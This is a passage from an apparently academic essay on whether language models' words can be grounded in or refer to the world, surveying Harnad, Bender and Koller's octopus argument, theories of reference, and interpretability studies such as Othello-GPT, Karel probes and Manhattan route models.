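The two properties are real, but the inference from them is weak. A model can settle how to read "fish" without revising the vector at that word, because the vector at "rod" can draw on everything before it and record that "fish" was a verb. Klein admits this possibility, but says each position would have to carry information about the whole structure so far, and he sees no obvious mechanism for that. Ordinary computers do something similar. Their memory is a row of numbered cells, and a program stores a tree in it by writing the number of one cell into another. The vector at "barks" could likewise contain the position of "dog", and a later attention layer could use that number to find "dog".

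Smolensky and colleagues describe a worked-out mechanism of this kind. Their system compiles programs into transformers in which the vector at each position has separate parts for the symbol, its position, the region of the text it belongs to, its field and its index. Attention can match several of these at once. By Klein's own definition, a structured record like this is more than a list. Again, people wrote the programs, so the example shows what the residual stream can hold but not what training puts there. Klein's own examples come from OpenAI's first GPT model. He was not entirely happy with his paper and archived it in August 2025 as an unfinished draft, though he stood by the general argument.

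Even if that argument succeeded, it would show only that transformers handle language differently from people. Klein assumes that language models produce text without understanding, but he adds that people often do so too, and he does not derive the claim from the format. He draws a comparison with butterflies and hummingbirds, which evolved long tongues separately because both feed on nectar. A different mechanism can still do the same job. Researchers can change the relevant activations and observe the verb to find out whether a trained transformer tracks which noun goes with which verb.

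## Whether words learned only from text can be about the world

A transformer that links "barks" to "dog" in "the dog that chased the cats barks" has connected one word with another. Referential understanding requires a connection between "dog" and dogs, and a model that has received only text has had no contact with dogs. Specialists disagree about how much this matters. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-processing researchers split about evenly in a 2022 survey over whether training on text alone could give a model more than a trivial understanding of language.

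### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one unknown string of characters, finds only more unknown strings, and never arrives at what any of them means. Harnad thinks the task is difficult but possible for an adult who already speaks a language. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, using their knowledge of what people tend to write about and how often each sign occurs. He thinks it is impossible for a learner with no first language. In a footnote, he adds that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. Thirty years later, language models were trained in roughly this way, from large collections of text.

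Harnad proposes connecting some words to the world without using other words. By seeing horses, a learner gradually acquires a detector for the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys. "Horse" then names whatever sets off the detector. If the learner acquires "stripes" in the same way, "zebra" can mean "horse" with "stripes" without needing its own detector, and the learner could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one.

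Most words can be grounded in other words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a person must learn in some other way before a dictionary can supply the rest. Every circle of definitions must contain at least one of these words. If a dictionary defines "buy" through "sell" and "sell" through "buy", the reader must have learned one of the two elsewhere. A language model trained only on text has learned none of its words elsewhere, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded for this reason.

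The obvious remedy is to give the computer a body, as the robot reply to Searle's Chinese room proposes. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) illustrates this reply with a robot that moves around a Beijing marketplace, seeing and handling the things people there talk about. Searle answers that if he sat inside the robot doing the computer's work, he would manipulate the camera's signals without knowing that they came from a camera, and they would be "just more Chinese" (quoted in *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, 2025).

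Searle's answer shows that the man in the robot would not know what the symbols were about, but not that they were about nothing. A postal worker can sort a sealed letter without knowing that it is about a horse. Harnad agrees with Searle that plugging a camera into a finished symbol system would not solve the problem, but he thinks the right kind of detectors would. To pass his test, a system with such detectors must hold a conversation as well as a person does, and also sort, identify and describe the objects its words refer to. Even then, he says, nobody could be certain that it had subjective meaning, that is, experiential understanding.

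Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulate arbitrary symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks among them, and proposed using one to detect horses. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models face the same difficulty, which they call the vector grounding problem. A model's vectors are not arbitrary, since their positions depend on the contexts in which words occur, but those contexts consist of more words.

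"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding ties a word to what it is about, sensorimotor grounding ties it to perception and movement, and relational grounding ties it to other words. Communicative grounding is the common ground that two speakers establish, and epistemic grounding ties statements to a source of knowledge such as a database. The vector grounding problem concerns only referential grounding, so a model could in principle have a word that refers to horses without any sense of what a horse looks or smells like.

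### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) turned Harnad's worry into an argument about language models. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate uninhabited islands, who find telegraphs and chat through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will answer A.

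One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the building instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never seen rope or a coconut and cannot build the catapult. But B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has no idea what to say. Bender and Koller remark that A would discover the deception at this point if A survived the bear.

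Their argument depends on definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

that pairs each expression in $E$ with the communicative intents in $I$ that people can use it to evoke. To understand an expression $e$ is to recover the intent $i$ behind it. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that a hand should go inside the coat. Intents concern things outside language, and the training text contains only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that the text does not carry enough signal for anyone to learn $M$ from it, whatever the architecture and however much text there is.

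Bender and Koller describe two further thought experiments. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair because the training data lack what the tests require, and say that this is their point.

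The octopus story contains two claims, and they have fared differently. The first is a prediction that a system trained on form will eventually reveal that it lacks understanding. Bender and Koller gave the story's plea for help with a bear to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals", got no correct answer in five attempts, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. OpenAI had already published results for GPT-3, also trained only on text, which added two-digit numbers almost without error when given a few examples.

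Part of the trouble with comparing O to a language model is that O overheard only two people's small talk, whereas a language model has read wilderness guides. Bender and Koller answer that more text would make no difference, because people keep having new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes that a system which lacks meaning can only memorise, when it could do much more than that without grasping people's intentions.

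The other claim is that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because it has never connected the word with the object. This is the claim about reference, and O's fluency would not refute it, however great.

The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller exempt models whose training data mark how pieces of text relate, as reading-comprehension exercises do. They also concede that GitHub contains unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, though they think a learner would need a programmer's help to recognise the tests. Chat models are trained further on people's ratings, so strictly speaking the argument applies to them only before that training.

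Bender and Koller's evidence from children has a similar limit. Babies from English-speaking homes can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a visitor who plays with them, but not from Mandarin television, and toddlers learn words best when an adult names what both are looking at. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but they don't show whether a system that learns differently, and from thousands of times as much text, needs the same help.

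### What the parrot was

In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mainly about the risks of ever larger models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper's definition of a stochastic parrot, which *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes in full, describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper also offers an explanation of why the results seem meaningful. As *Artificial nor intelligent* recounts it, readers bring their own competence in the language to any text, whatever produced it, so they supply the meaning themselves, as A did with the octopus's messages.

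Mitchell returned to the phrase in a March 2026 post, *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, saying that the framing was meant to name a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that models that produce it are intelligent. Mitchell is right that this inference is invalid, as Block's conversational machine shows. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that exposing the mistake was a goal of the 2021 argument, not something it implied.

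The objection seems fair. The claim that models stitch together remembered sequences "without any reference to meaning" is about what happens in a model, and it could be false even if everyone who denied it reasoned badly. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls this claim either irrelevant or wrong in every detail. That goes too far in the other direction, because the claim combines two questions that need different evidence. Researchers can investigate whether models stitch together remembered sequences by examining their internal workings, but whether the models' words refer to anything depends partly on what reference is.

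### Roles, borrowed names and trained functions

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that meaning requires reference. On their functional role account, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which nobody learned by having one pointed out. Knowing what a prime number is requires knowing how it relates to division, whole numbers and the number one, and text contains many such relations.

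This reply is convincing for prime numbers but less so for coconuts. Someone who knew how "coconut" relates to every other word, but not which objects any of those words refer to, would lack the referential understanding that most speakers have. Piantadosi and Hill give a reason to credit models with representational understanding even if referential understanding is out of reach.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that words learned only from text could refer to things in the world. They draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that what a word refers to need not depend on what the speaker knows. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. Kripke's example is the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic that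 Richard Dedekind had discovered earlier. When these people credit Peano with the discovery, they are saying something false about Peano, not something true about Dedekind, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano himself.

Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's training text also has a history, because it consists of sentences that people wrote about Peano, elms and coconuts. An ant that happens to trace the letters "Peano" in the sand refers to nobody, since its track has no connection with Peano. A model's output is connected to him through its training text, and they suggest that this may be enough for its words to refer. The octopus would then be in Putnam's position, because it can't pick out a coconut but got the word from people who can.

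Kripke added that whoever takes over a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because they like the sound is not using the name to refer to the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything, so it may not meet this condition. Training does make it use "Napoleon" as its sources did, and one could argue that this is enough without the intention. Even so, borrowing a name's reference doesn't require understanding the name, since a recorded station announcement can refer to Birmingham without the loudspeaker understanding it.

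Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can connect a model's internal states to the world. On their account of function, an internal state is about France if training kept it because it carried information about France. They think models trained on human ratings are especially good candidates, because when raters reward true answers, the facts about France affect which internal states are kept. The world is then part of the model's causal history, even though the model received only text.

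Schüle takes the opposite view of this stage of training. Earlier GPT models had much the same semantic abilities before anyone applied such methods, so Schüle thinks the methods control a model's output and leave its core semantics largely unchanged. Both views could be right about the facts, because if function depends on history, a state can gain a new function without changing, as a stone does when someone keeps it to hold a door open. A more serious difficulty is that raters see only a tiny share of the things a model can talk about. It's doubtful whether rewarding accurate answers about France gives the model's states for a village in Paraguay the function of tracking that village. One would have to argue that raters reward accuracy in general, and that the states for the village persist as part of whatever general machinery produces accurate answers.

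### Answering for what one says

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) disagrees with all these replies because they locate meaning in the model or its history. Fenoglio starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from "language games", shared activities such as warning, promising, joking and explaining. Wittgenstein imagined a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation returns. If nobody else could check an entry, whatever seemed right to the diarist would be right, and "S" would have no correct use. Fenoglio concludes that correctness exists only where people can hold one another to a standard.

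The philosopher Robert Brandom describes assertion as taking on a commitment. Other people keep track of each speaker's commitments, ask for reasons, and stop trusting speakers who give none. When a chatbot tells a nurse the dose of a drug, the nurse decides whether to believe it, and the nurse and the hospital answer for the consequences. The chatbot takes on no commitment. According to Fenoglio, this would remain true of a far more capable model, because taking part in the practice is a matter of holding a position rather than having an ability. Neither tests of behaviour nor discoveries about a model's internal states could establish that it holds this position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position.

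The account explains well why nobody can hand responsibility to a chatbot, but it explains understanding less well. Even if only a community can settle what counts as correct addition, it doesn't follow that only its members can add correctly, or can do so because they have the right procedure. The rules of chess exist only because people keep to them, but a chess program that leaves its king in check has made an illegal move, whether or not anyone holds the program responsible. Fenoglio could reply that the move is illegal only by human standards. That is true, but it is also true of a human beginner's illegal moves. If understanding means having a standing among speakers, models lack it by definition, but whether they understand in any of the four senses distinguished earlier remains to be investigated.

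### Theorems about learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller used stories to argue that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried to prove when it is enough and when it isn't. Their learner has no access to what expressions stand for, but it can make unlimited queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The answers are an idealised version of the assertions in text and code, such as a line of a program asserting that two quantities are equal. The learner has to give each expression an internal representation so that two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same meaning.

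If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, and represents the given expression by the first one with the same value. In simple arithmetic, "2 + 2", "8 − 4" and "1 + 3" are all represented by "4". The procedure works for any language of this kind, though it is too slow to be practical.

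If an expression's value can change with context, the learner can fail. For example, a command might give "true" as long as some counter is below a limit. The limit could be a million in one language and a billion in another, while a third language has no limit, so the command always means the same as "true". A learner that has checked a finite number of contexts and found "true" each time still cannot tell whether a higher count would give a different answer. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some classes of such languages, no computable procedure is right about all of them. Human languages have many expressions whose value depends on context, such as "she", "here" and "the president".

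The negative theorem rules out only a learner that is always exactly right, a standard people don't meet either. In the counter example, somebody who could run the command but not read its code would be equally stuck, so the difficulty comes at least partly from learning from finitely many cases. The positive theorem is also limited, because a learner can discover that "2 + 2" and "4" go together without connecting either with four apples. Merrill and colleagues call this achievement "emulation" of meaning, and it corresponds to representational understanding.

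Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Linzen (2022) found another route in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. "Three dogs are barking" entails "A dog is barking". The proof assumes that the text comes from speakers who tell the truth and avoid saying what they have already made clear, and that the model has learned the probabilities of their texts perfectly. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability of a text that consists of sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$, and $p(x)$ for that of a text that consists of $x$ alone. If $x$ entails $y$, then

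$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y)}$$

The right-hand side measures how often speakers repeat themselves. After "Three dogs are barking", the sentence "A dog is barking" adds no information, so speakers should say it there as rarely as they repeat themselves. Suppose they repeat "A dog is barking" once for every thousand times they say it and stop. Then they should also say it after "Three dogs are barking" once for every thousand times they say "Three dogs are barking" and stop. After "The cat is asleep", "A dog is barking" does add information, so the ratio will be higher. Someone who knew only the probabilities could therefore work out which sentences entail which.

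Real people do not write as the theory assumes, and Merrill, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2024) checked what difference this makes. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, they applied a similar test to the probabilities that trained models give to pairs of natural sentences. The test identified entailment well above chance across many models and collections of sentences, though far from perfectly. But models gave a sentence a relatively *higher* probability after one that entailed it, the reverse of the pattern the theory predicts. The researchers attribute this to the way people explain themselves, since writers often summarize what they have just said or draw a conclusion from it, and the theory rules out both as redundant.

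The probabilities do contain information about entailment, but the theory was wrong about how it gets there. This is decent evidence that models learn relations of meaning between sentences by predicting text. It doesn't help settle whether their words refer to things in the world, because if "dog" and "cat" were swapped in every text ever written, the pattern of entailments would have the same shape.

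### Models that arrive at the same geometry

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the shape of a model's representations comes from the world. They compared models trained separately on images or text. For about a thousand captioned pictures, they found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two lists had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with a good vision model. They propose that networks with different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

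They also describe idealised conditions under which this must happen. Some training methods make the dot product of two vectors approach, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the things the vectors stand for:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This number is high when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose camels appear in one scene in 100, sand in one in 100, and both in one in 200. By chance, both would appear in one scene in 10,000, so the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. Suppose also that one model is given a photograph of every scene and another a written description, and that each kind of thing always produces its own pattern of pixels and its own word. The counts are then the same for both models, and so are the dot products. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ at most by a rotation or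 a reflection.

Real descriptions leave a lot out. Bender and Koller note that people rarely mention that a dog has four legs, so words need not be distributed as things are. The measured agreement is also modest. The best score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect, which means the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. By chance they would share about one in a hundred. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference.

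The agreement between text models is much stronger. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues worked with embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. They translated one model's vectors into another's without having both models' vectors for any passage. Their method trains networks to carry vectors from each model into a common space and out again. The training pushes translated vectors to be indistinguishable from real ones, vectors translated there and back to return to where they started, and similarities between vectors to stay the same. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, and the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without error. The researchers present this partly as a security problem, since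 a thief who steals only vectors can learn something about the documents behind them.

Bender and Koller anticipated a case like this when they discussed programs that learn to translate between two human languages from separate texts in each, without any example translations. They wrote that if such programs became as good as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation turned out not to require meaning.

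If the arrangement of a model's word vectors matches the arrangement of things, one could line up the two and read off what each word refers to. The number of ways to line them up depends on their shape. Four words at the corners of a square can be paired with four objects at the corners of a square in 24 ways, eight of which preserve all the distances. If the distances between the four corners are all different, only one pairing preserves them. With tens of thousands of words, an accidental symmetry is unlikely, and even a rough match might be enough to identify what most words refer to.

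A few known pairs make the task easier still. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small grid written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly. It still did so when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they assigned the words at random. The model seems to have relied mostly on relations it had learned from text, using the examples to line them up with the grid.

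Critics of the claim that word vectors refer to things by sharing their structure can use an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had said that science tells us only about the structure of the world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure we like, if we can freely choose which relations between the members count. The word vectors would therefore fit camels and sand, but also the books in a library under some contrived set of relations. A defender will reasonably say that only natural relations should count, such as similarity or occurring together. But that restriction comes from whoever compares the vectors with the world, or from the history that shaped them, and not from the vectors themselves.

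The invented street plan that happens to match Toronto raises the same problem without contrived relations, because it fits the city perfectly but is not about it. A match in shape can therefore help someone discover what words refer to, but it doesn't make the words refer to anything. For language models, however, the match is not a coincidence. Their vectors have this shape because people looked at camels and sand and wrote about them. The argument from shared geometry is much more persuasive when combined with Mandelkern and Linzen's history of words or Coelho Mollo and Millière's functions.

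### Pictures and tools

Many current models also take in images, so the premise that they know only text does not apply to them. A model that can mark the coconut in a photograph can do something the octopus could not. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text together with photographs, to the extent that the photographs reveal what speakers intend.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious, and conclude that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Vision-language models are commonly trained to predict whether a picture and a caption belong together, which places matching pictures and captions close to each other in one space and teaches the model to associate pixels with words. Searle would say the pixels are just more symbols the model doesn't understand, and Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that an association between two kinds of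 input is not yet reference. The association between "coconut" and pictures of coconuts becomes reference if training selects it because it tracks real coconuts. Image input probably does affect how much a model's states capture, and the concepts of text-only models differ measurably from people's where the senses matter most.

Tools let a model act as well as perceive. If a model with access to a computer deletes a file and then tries to open it, the attempt fails. Van Duijn and colleagues count this failure as feedback from the world on the model's use of "file" and "delete". Here, the relevant world is a computer, so the model deals with the things themselves rather than descriptions of them. But the feedback still arrives mostly as text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers train the model further on the record. The model also can't be hurt by anything that happens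 to the file. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such actions change a model's internal representations.

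## Small models trained on games, programs and maps

Nobody can write down everything that ordinary text is about, so it is hard to check how much of the world a language model has captured. Some researchers therefore train a small transformer from scratch on sequences from a world they know completely, such as a board game. After every move, they can compare the model's internal states with the true state of the game. They also know what is in the training data, so they can test the model on cases it cannot have memorised. Researchers study small networks that learn modular addition for the same reasons.

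### Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the game of Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

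The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are filled at the start). It received only lists of moves, with no indication that there was a board, that there were two colours, or that C4 lies next to C5. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. In new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

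Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise, but Li and colleagues checked by training another version without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This withheld a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, which rules out recall of whole move lists. Some positions from the withheld games also arise from other openings, but the model received only moves.

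Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. This difference makes it less likely that the probes were computing the board from a record of the moves in the activations.

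Editing the activations gave better evidence. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. If the model used this information, its predictions should now fit the altered board. They took the model's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted wrong inclusions and wrong omissions. Each wrong move in the top $N$ displaces a right one, so it counts as two errors. The predictions had 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it, or about one wrong move in every 17 cases. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors per case. A model that had only learned which lists of moves are common would have had no basis for predicting moves on those boards. The edited model also chose moves that were illegal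 in the actual game but legal on the altered board, as one would expect if its activations represent the board.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that Othello-GPT linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, so their failure wrongly suggested that the board had no simple geometric form inside the model.

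Suppose the activations contain +1 for a square if the disc on it is the current player's and −1 if it is the opponent's. Because the players alternate, +1 means black on odd moves and white on even ones, so no single direction lets a linear probe identify "black" on every move. The probe can still recognise empty squares. If it did this perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right about 73 per cent of the time over a whole game, close to the 75 per cent that the linear colour probes reached. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent.

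This also made the edits much simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the running vector at every layer:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,d$$

Here $x$ is the running vector, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per case, about as low as with the earlier step-by-step method. Pushing towards "empty" erased a disc from the model's board, with 0.02 errors per case.

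Nanda and colleagues also traced part of how the model computes the board. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The first attention layer passes on which squares have been played, and after that layer a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones 99 per cent of the time. The model also has directions in its activations that represent which discs the latest move flipped.

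If the model worked out its moves from the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the thirtieth move on, this happened less and less often. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Editing the model's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model was still using it. The model probably combines the board with quicker rules and relies on the board less as the game goes on.

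Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues plotted the directions that their probes used for the 64 squares and found that neighbouring squares tended to lie close together, roughly in the shape of a board. But probes of the untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid, so some of the structure must come from the game data and the probes rather than from what the network learned.

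In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, some with seven billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they produced two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Prior training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

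Yuan and Søgaard also compared models without using probes. They rotated one model's vectors to fit another's, and the resulting cosine similarities ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board. That is hard to accept, because the measurements compare models with one another and not with the board. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games and still got more than a quarter of their moves wrong in the random games. The similarity could reflect much besides the positions of the discs, so the edits to Othello-GPT remain the better evidence.

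Yuan and Søgaard also present their results as a counterexample to Harnad's symbol grounding problem. But Othello-GPT's states would fit a game played with coins or playing cards just as well, if the rules were the same. The experiments support representational understanding of a closed world of 64 squares, but they give no reason to think that "C4", as the model uses it, refers to any particular square.

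### Whether the probe does the work

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on data closer to language. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid, and limited it to five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text showed five pairs of grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. After training on half a million such texts, the model wrote a correct program for new pairs of grids 92 per cent of the time.

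This model had no help from a programmer, though Bender and Koller had thought a learner would need it to make use of such pairs. The training texts never showed the robot's position partway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's internal states as it wrote programs, to predict the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. A linear probe scored 63 per cent on a combined measure of the three, and their most powerful probe scored 82 per cent. The scores rose during the second half of training, along with the share of correct programs.

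But a probe is trained on the right answers. If the activations contained only a list of the commands so far, a powerful probe might learn to carry them out and find the robot by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had earlier proposed giving every word a random label and checking whether the probe learns those labels equally well. That control wouldn't detect the problem here, because random labels for the robot's states have nothing to do with the commands. A probe that carried out the commands would fail to learn the labels, just like a probe that only read the robot's state from the activations.

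Jin and Rinard kept the model, its activations and its programs the same but changed what the commands meant. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict those positions from the activations. If the activations encode only the list of commands, probes should learn the new positions as easily as the original ones.

| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | Most powerful probe |
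|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Left and right exchanged | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| All five reassigned | 53.1% | 76.1% |

Scores fell each time, which supports the view that the model itself had worked out something about the robot, though it is less clear how much. Exchanging left and right mirrors the robot's path except where obstacles interfere, so a probe could read the real path and reflect it, and one would expect only a small drop. The larger drop in the last row may have another cause. Two of the five commands turn the robot in the original language, but four do after the reassignment, so its direction is harder to follow whatever the activations contain. The most powerful probe still scored 76 per cent for a language the model had never encountered, which is a good reason not to trust a high score from such a probe on its own.

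Jin and Rinard also report that the activations contain information about where the robot will be after commands the model hasn't written yet, but this evidence is weaker. Two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3 per cent, while predicting that the robot would stay in its current state would have scored 75.6. One command ahead, predicting no change did better than the probe. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the activations, so we have less reason than with Othello to think that the model uses the robot's position when it writes the next command.

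### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found models that predict very well without a coherent picture of their world. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into text, listing the start, the destination and a compass direction for each stretch of street. The true map has 4,580 intersections. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes altered by simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

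All three models were excellent by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and between 96 and 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of places that had not appeared together in its training data. A linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from the activations.

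Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one move at a time is a poor test, and illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. Any column is legal until it fills up. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random will therefore make legal moves in over 99 per cent of positions. To find out whether a model keeps track of the state, one has to look at longer continuations. A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode says which ones matter. If $L(s)$ is the set of all legal continuations of a sequence $s$, then in the simplest description of such a world,

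$$\text{state}(s_1)=\text{state}(s_2)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad L(s_1)=L(s_2)$$

This gives two tests. When two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, the model should accept the same continuations after both. When the routes lead to different places, some continuations are possible after only one of them, and the model should accept those only after that route. Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to their own models and to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The table also shows the accuracy of the best probes. For Othello, this figure comes from Li and colleagues and is measured per square.

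| Training data | Probe accuracy | Same state recognised | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Routes with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 91% | 0% | 27% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The Othello-GPT that trained on random games passes, so the best-known result in this field survives a much harder test. The championship version fails, although its probe score looks respectable. (An accuracy of 91 per cent per square leaves about six squares wrong on every board.)

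Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets and added a new one only when a route required it. For the model trained on random wanderings, the map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. Any algorithm that has to fit invalid routes will add some false streets, so they ran it again on correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan, which means the model's errors were more than random deviations from an accurate map.

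The failure made the shortest-route model bad at handling detours. When the researchers gave each turn a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes averaged a little under 40 turns, and about a third of routes that long would contain at least one detour, so the model must have failed on nearly every route that had one. When the chance was 10 per cent, only 8 per cent of its routes were valid. The model trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were replaced.

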